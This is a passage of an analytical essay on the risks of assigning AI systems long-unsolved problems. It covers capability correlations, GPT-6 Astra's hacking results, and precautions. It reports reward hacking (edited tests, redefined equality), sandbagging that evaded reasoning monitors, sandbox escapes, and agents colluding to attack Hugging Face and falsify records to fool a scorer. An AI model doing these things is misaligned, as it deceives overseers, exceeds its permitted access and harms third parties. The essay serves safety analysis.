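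Most of the experiment used a strong model to improve much weaker ones, whereas superalignment requires the reverse. In one attempt at the reverse, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for efforts to build a chain of successors, but the step was very small, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same score used to judge its success.

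AI doesn't have to be more capable than the best human researchers to help fix narrow faults that people can already measure. An agent that costs $4 an hour and can keep trying variations can find good fixes quickly. This fits the first stage of Carlsmith's plan, and it makes the choice on page 190 between useless and dangerous AI look too stark.

The result may not extend to superintelligence, because the experiment worked only where researchers already had a test. Some faults may be too rare to show up in testing, and others may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their fixes would last through the long further training that companies give their models.

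Feedback would be slower too. The agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. A task that takes a person a year would take a model more than five weeks even at ten times human speed, so 150 attempts would take about fifteen years unless researchers ran many at once. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

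## Whether ability in one domain brings dangerous ability in others

A few of the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment tried to cheat. If premise 4 is right, a system that could solve a long-unsolved problem would also have more worrying skills, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers and planning against opponents. This raises the question of where a system that works on mathematics would get those skills.

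### The planning argument

The usual explanation is that hard research needs general skills. A mathematician trying to prove a difficult theorem has no ready method, so she has to keep a distant goal in mind, break it into smaller ones, notice when an approach has stopped working and find a way around the obstacle. She may have to learn a new field or ask for more computing time. A system that can do all this for a proof could in principle do it for any other goal, and the obstacle might then be a monitoring program or a person who wants to switch the system off.

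People who argue this way usually accept that a specialised program could prove theorems for alignment researchers without being dangerous, but they doubt that this would help much. In their view, most of the work is figuring out how one mind can build another that does what it wants, and a system that can contribute to that kind of thinking is already capable enough to be a threat.

They also argue that an AI capable of solving alignment would learn about its own aims. Developers' instructions always contain gaps and conflicts, and an AI that asked about each one would never finish anything, so it would have to become good at weighing competing aims. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems. If its own aims differed from its developers', it would probably notice, and might then wonder why it should help them.

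That conclusion depends on the AI having aims that differ from ours. Such an AI might well discover this, but the argument gives no reason to think an AI would have such aims. Some researchers also hope to get useful work from AI systems that know their aims differ from ours, by watching them closely and limiting what they can do.

The planning argument is weaker when people do the planning. The system that worked on the Grothendieck constant, for example, needed people to tell it when to change direction. The argument fits OpenAI's unit distance model better, since that model worked alone. Even so, outwitting people requires predicting how they will respond, which proving a conjecture does not. A system could be excellent at overcoming mathematical obstacles without being any good at predicting people's responses.

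### Uneven skills

Specialised systems such as AlphaFold2 are poor counterexamples to the planning argument, because they don't plan research projects. The better question is whether a general-purpose model could be brilliant at mathematics and still be bad at deception.

Some people expect AI to surpass humans in mathematics without being dangerously good at deception, because our ancestors had to deal with liars for a very long time but never had to prove theorems. If an AI's abilities all rose at the same pace, it would overtake us in mathematics long before it could reliably fool us, and in between we could use its proofs fairly safely. Human experts can also be uneven in this way, superb at finding flaws in software but hopeless at lying to a colleague.

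Nobody has shown that AI abilities will develop in this order. Evolution has not stopped many people from falling for crude frauds, and an AI's abilities need not improve at the same pace. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human conversation, much of it persuasive and some of it dishonest, and companies then train it to give answers that people like. It could become good at deceiving people before it becomes good at mathematics.

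OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the model that settled five of the Erdős conjectures, could deliberately do badly on a test without alerting the programs that monitor its written reasoning. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. Testers had pushed it to do these things, so the results show its ability to deceive, not its tendency to do so. The monitors were also software, which may be easier to fool than a suspicious expert, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. But a strong mathematical model already has some skill at concealment, so it would be unwise to rely on deception arriving much later than mathematical ability.

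### How far abilities rise together

Researchers can measure whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks, or standard tests, and calculated the rank correlation between them, which measures how similarly they ranked the models that had taken both. A correlation of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The analysis covered 15 benchmarks (17 in another part of the same page), and every pair had at least five models in common.

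Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Other analyses suggest the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor, an underlying quantity inferred from scores that rise together, accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper notes that one reason may be that many benchmarks test much the same thing. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) measured how far ability in each of 56 subjects departed from general ability, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no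 relation). The median was only 0.106, but the largest was 0.749, so ability in at least one subject differed greatly from general ability.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. If release date accounted for half the variation in each of two skills and nothing else connected them, their correlation would still be 0.5.

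Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. The study used a July 2026 leaderboard and focused on 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. (One model can have several configurations because users can set how long it reasons.) The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences in that factor. When Zhu subtracted the trend over time from every score, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. So models of a similar age still tend to be strong or weak across the benchmarks, though less consistently.

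Kearns made a similar correction for scale in the 2026 study that Zhu used as a template. Removing the part of each score that a model's scale predicts lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

The number of abilities researchers find also depends on their method. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors. The comprehension factor had correlations of only 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu found that with simpler statistical methods, several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than one factor did, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. Epoch AI's index can't show how many abilities there are, because its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts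 by placing every model on a single scale.

A bigger gap in this evidence is that none of Epoch AI's categories covers deception, manipulation or strategy against an opponent. Zhu's benchmarks, which include academic knowledge, scientific coding and paid professional work, don't cover those abilities either. The correlations make it likely that a model good at mathematics can also write software, but they provide little evidence about whether it can deceive people.

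### Why one skill need not require another

Pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in French, even though French doesn't require mathematics. This is partly because good schools teach both subjects well. The abilities of AI models may also improve together because a company with more money, data and computing power can improve its next model at everything its customers want.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because developers work on all of them. Premise 4 is much easier to defend in the deep world,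 where a model could hardly become a great mathematician without also becoming better at deception.

The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, which accounted for about half the variation in scores, the next largest pattern separated models good at *agentic* tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

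If the planning argument is right, models that are better at hard mathematics should also be better at long practical tasks. In general they were, but among models of similar overall ability, those better at one tended to be worse at the other. This second pattern was only borderline significant, and it was found in models available in late 2025.

A direct test would compare two models whose training differed in only one kind of material. If developers removed everything about computer security from one model's training and it still learned to attack computers as it got better at mathematics, the skills would be closely connected. If it didn't, the correlation would be due more to what developers chose to teach. Epoch AI suggests an easier test: find an unusual task that models haven't been trained on and see whether performance on it rises with general ability. This is difficult for outsiders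 because they don't know what the models have been trained on.

### GPT-6 Astra's record

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra in both mathematics and cybersecurity, a plainly dangerous domain. On September 1st, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put there. Two days later, the launch announcement reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers.

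A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. This second ability is close to what the planning argument describes.

The announcement also allows a small comparison between models. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge across many subjects.

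| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ExploitGym | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 30.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 28.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 30.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 22.0% | 63.6% |

The models rank in nearly the same order for attacking software as for mathematics. On the broad exam, though, Astra ranks last of the four models with a score. Five models are far too few to support a general rule, and testing conditions may have differed between companies.

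The system card gives an example of this ability. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra had to find unknown flaws, combine them and get past a defence that blocked its first solution, much as a mathematician gets past an obstacle in a proof.

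Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

Other abilities rose less or not at all. On a test of predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, Astra scored 0.42 and Sol 0.43, well below the 0.75 that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Astra was better than Sol at finding faults in OpenAI's research experiments but stayed below the company's indicator for "High" ability at improving AI.

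One plausible reason why ability in mathematics and hacking rose together is that a computer can check both. Lean can check a proof, and an attack on a program either works or fails, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. By contrast, predicting what a virus will do usually requires a laboratory. If this explanation is right, Astra's record reflects which skills are easy to train as much as any deep connection between them, but a company that deploys Astra still gets both its mathematical and its hacking ability.

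### Ability, inclination and access

Premise 4 concerns *ability*, but danger also depends on *inclination*, meaning what the system tends to do, and on *access*, meaning the tools, networks and people it can reach. A model that could attack a hospital's computers is dangerous only if it can reach them and either it or someone using it tries to attack them. OpenAI's description of the Critical level includes the condition "with the right tools and access".

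A model that is better at attacking computer systems is not necessarily more inclined to attack them. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra*, or 48% according to the launch announcement. Astra never did, although it was the more capable attacker.

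That result is encouraging, but it comes from a company testing its own product. OpenAI later added to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. A model that would not attack anyone unprompted can still be dangerous if a criminal gets it to help.

To see how much access matters, suppose a company has a model try to prove a conjecture under two setups. In the first, the model can only send proofs to Lean and read the error messages. It has no internet connection, and the company keeps only a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the same model is an agent that can browse the internet, install programs, send messages and rent computers. Its ability to find a proof is the same in both, apart from whatever it learns online.

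Now suppose the company runs 10,000 copies, and one in every thousand tries to do something outside its task. These numbers are invented, but they show how the factors combine:

1. Ten copies try to go outside the task in either arrangement.
2. If half of those with internet access succeed, five of them do something harmful.
3. The copies that can only use Lean first have to break through two barriers, for example a flaw in the checking software and then one in the machine that contains it. If each barrier fails one time in ten, a copy that tries has a one in a hundred chance of getting out, so the expected number of escapes is 0.1.

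With the same model, the restricted arrangement is fifty times safer. Halving the model's tendency to stray would halve the expected number of incidents in both arrangements.

But greater ability can give a model more access. If the model were good enough to break each barrier half the time, the expected number of escapes would rise from 0.1 to 2.5. OpenAI tested something similar with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain and filter what models do. Astra broke through 10 of them and Sol only one. The company says its security also relies on further layers behind this software. Even so, a restriction that holds one model may fail against the next, so developers can't assume that access will stay fixed as ability rises.

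### Where premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is usually false for specialised systems. A program that can only search for proofs cannot use a network connection and has no information about people, however good its proofs are. The exceptions are programs whose speciality is itself dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or designing toxins.

General-purpose models that are very capable in one domain often have dangerous abilities in others, because companies train them to do many things at once. A model that proves a famous conjecture therefore probably has strong abilities elsewhere, though solving the conjecture is not the cause. Its developers can learn more about those abilities by testing the model than by considering how many years the conjecture was open. They should test it before assigning it a hard problem, because a model that fails to solve the problem may be just as good at attacking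 computers as one that succeeds.

Premise 4 is most convincing when the task is about people or AI. A system that invents ways to catch a scheming model has to work out how such a model might hide, and one that designs secure software has to think like an attacker. Not all alignment research requires this, as Chen and colleagues' results on sycophancy show. But an AI that solved the whole alignment problem would need to understand deception deeply, even if it had no inclination to deceive.

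Restricting an AI system's access protects people less when the system works on alignment than when it works on mathematics. A company can confine a system that works on a conjecture and release only a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified. If the system works on alignment, people have to read its advice and use it to build the next AI, so the system can influence the world through them without connecting to a network.

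## What can go wrong when such a task is assigned

Premises 3 and 4 trace the danger of a long-unsolved problem to the ability of the system that solves it. But in some of the worst AI incidents of 2026, the systems were failing at their tasks, often because the tasks had no solution. Someone who assigns an open problem usually can't tell whether the system will fail quickly, keep trying for days or succeed, and any of these can end badly.

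### When the system can't solve the problem

A system that can't do a task may produce something that only looks like success. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting how people measure success instead of doing what they asked. Researchers can measure it by giving models tasks that nobody could complete honestly, since any passing result must then come from reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from two collections of programming problems, in which a model writes code to fit a written description and a set of tests checks the code. In one version, the researchers changed a single test so that it contradicted the description. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 4, the changed test might require 5. In a second version, they kept the correct test and added the wrong one, so the tests also contradicted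 each other. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models, still passed 76% of the 349 software-repair tasks in the first version, but only 2.9% of 103 shorter, contest-style problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result it required, or redefined "equals" so that a comparison always returned true.

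The table gives cheating rates on the software-repair tasks with contradictory tests.

| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions and a way to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller drop |
| o3 | Not given | 49% | 12% |

Instructions mattered more on the contest problems, where the strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

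These models are now old, and the tasks differ from an open conjecture because a model could see the contradiction by reading the description and the tests, whereas nothing in the statement of a conjecture shows that it is out of reach. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because a model has to understand a program before it can cheat convincingly.

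Newer models also cheat on tasks that do have a solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises that require them to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by AISI, reports that every model examined sometimes broke those rules. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI warns that it may have missed some cases.

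Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. So a developer can't assume that a more capable system will be either more or less honest about failing.

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative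 long tasks then have no data.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The job that the model has an even chance of completing would take a skilled person a day and a half by the lowest figure and nearly seven working weeks by the highest.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since that suggests OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

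People can report false success too, as OpenAI did in October 2025 with its mistaken claim about Erdős problems. When the task is to prove a conjecture, Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the question was read correctly. Aletheia probably misread Erdős's questions by accident, but training that rewarded a model for every proof Lean accepted would encourage more misreadings.

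### When the system keeps trying

Persistence helps with long-unsolved problems, but it also gives a system more time to find ways round its restrictions. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture found such ways during limited use inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20th 2026) reports that the company paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught.

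In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, entrants post them on the public website GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Other entrants used them in a series of record-breaking entries.

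In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the monitor missed only behaviour that the company considered minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

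By the time OpenAI published this, agents in one of its evaluations had attacked another company. On July 8th, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

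The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible. ExploitGym asks a model to attack a program through one particular flaw, and some of the flaws turned out to be useless for an attack, which the test's developers had not intended. The attack developed roughly as follows:

1. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task honestly, and set up a message board to ask for help.
2. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any of the tasks.
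3. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had got by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to mislead it, including ways to falsify the records.
4. Some thought that data held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. When one agent found a way in, hundreds of others joined.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check on how agents got the answer, so the simple cheat would probably have worked on the first day.

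The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so they may have missed some things.

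None of this required an agent more capable than the best individual. METR thinks the agents together achieved what even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from their results.

A single agent can also act outside the limits of its task. AISI once gave a model a hacking exercise that had no solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

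More agent-hours increase the risk that an agent will start something serious outside its task, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100,000 per agent-hour, a number invented for illustration. Giving an agent 72 hours on each of the 68 Erdős conjectures takes 4,896 agent-hours, with about a 5% chance of at least one such event. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem took up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would produce almost nine events on average. These figures assume that the agents act separately. If one agent can recruit hundreds of others, a single event may be much worse.

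### When the system succeeds

A correct solution can also be dangerous. Much of the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on factoring large numbers being hard. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly. Many able people have looked for a practical way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer, but nobody has found one.

Suppose an AI system finds a fast way to factor large numbers. Anybody could check its answers by multiplying, so the method would be easy to verify and very hard to contain. Whoever had it could forge digital signatures and read messages whose encryption relies on factoring being hard, including old messages that somebody had saved. The method might fit on a few pages, but replacing the affected encryption around the world would take years. A human mathematician who made the same discovery could cause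 the same harm.

The Millennium problems that OpenAI gave its agents on September 1st included a related question, P versus NP. Most experts expect that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and a proof of that would harm nobody. A proof that they can could break nearly all the encryption in use if it came with a practical method. It might not come with one, since a mathematician can prove that a fast method exists without finding it, or find one that is fast in theory but too slow to use.

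Other results are difficult to recognise as correct. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo made its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game. Researchers at first dismissed some physics experiments designed by a program as impossible, but later showed that they worked. In other cases, the system exploited a loophole and met the wording of the task but not its purpose.

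A brilliant answer and a hack can look equally wrong at first. In Go, the rest of the game soon shows which one a move was. Alignment research has no such test, so people might act on a wrong answer and never detect the error.

### Precautions that change the risks

Letting the system give up is easy, and it made a large difference to GPT-5 and o3 in ImpossibleBench. With an open problem, neither the system nor the people running it know whether a solution is within reach. The instructions should therefore make it acceptable to report failure honestly, including what the system tried and where it got stuck. But a system allowed to give up may stop too early, since most long-unsolved problems look hopeless for a while. ImpossibleBench found only a small loss of performance on ordinary programming tasks, but those are much shorter than a research problem.

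Honest failure matters even more in *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If a task has no solution, the model can earn the reward only by cheating, so it learns to cheat.

On September 29th, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of training, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends checking the training tasks by hand and with AI, penalising attempts to exploit them, and keeping records that agents can't alter. It also wants to develop *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI. The guidelines cover only training, so they wouldn't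 apply to a finished model working on an open problem.

By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Developers can also start with easier problems and move up to harder ones. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Some of the problems should be ones the system can't solve, because a model that behaves well while it is succeeding may behave differently when it is stuck. The problems also need to be long enough, since OpenAI's earlier tests missed the unit distance model's bad behaviour partly because they were meant for models that worked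 for shorter periods.

Limits on tools work well when the task doesn't need the tools. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at honest tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved honest performance but still allowed other kinds of cheating. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom's test showed that a mathematics agent can work with a stored library instead.

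Such limits can fail, so someone has to monitor the system. On September 20th, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration mistake. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

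A budget limit gives people regular chances to step in. A developer could stop 10,000 agents after a fixed number of hours, examine what they have done and decide whether to pay for more time, instead of letting them run until one succeeds.

Any check on the result should be independent of the system's own account, and the system should not be able to alter it. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AI monitors do better, but not well enough to rely on alone. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the more complex software tasks. One monitor accepted a model's excuse that it was keeping the program compatible with older versions.

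OpenAI has tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. According to BusinessToday, the first alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But the people who built the system knew about this attack, so the system may work less well against a different one.

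Before the work starts, the developer should also decide what success would reveal about the system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". A developer who expects an attempt to fail may not have those safeguards ready if it succeeds. The developer should consider effort too, because a proof that one agent finds in an afternoon suggests more ability than one that took 10,000 agents four days. For a problem like factoring, the developer should also decide beforehand who may see the method and whom to warn.

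### The cost of caution and of delay

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security, and says that stricter security has significantly delayed its research. The Navier–Stokes run cost an estimated $6.5 million, so monitoring it would add about $1.3 million, more than the prize for solving the problem. That is still a modest price if it prevents another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

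We would lose far more by refusing to assign hard problems at all. OpenAI predicts in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that some of AI's most transformative benefits will come from science and engineering, including from the same abilities that make a model dangerous. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but AlphaFold2 shows that the benefits can be real. Leaving a problem alone can also be risky. If a fast way to factor large numbers exists, it would be better for people who protect computer systems to learn of it before criminals do. A developer therefore has a reason to look for one, but only if it can keep the answer secret until others have replaced the encryption the method would break.

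A few weeks of extra checks would have harmed almost nobody in the case of Navier–Stokes, which had been open since 1934. But if a disease kills 1,000 people a day, delaying a cure by a month means about 30,000 more deaths. Medical research is also harder to confine, because a system looking for a cure may need laboratory equipment, patients' records and people willing to act on its advice, while one that proves theorems needs little more than a library and a proof checker.
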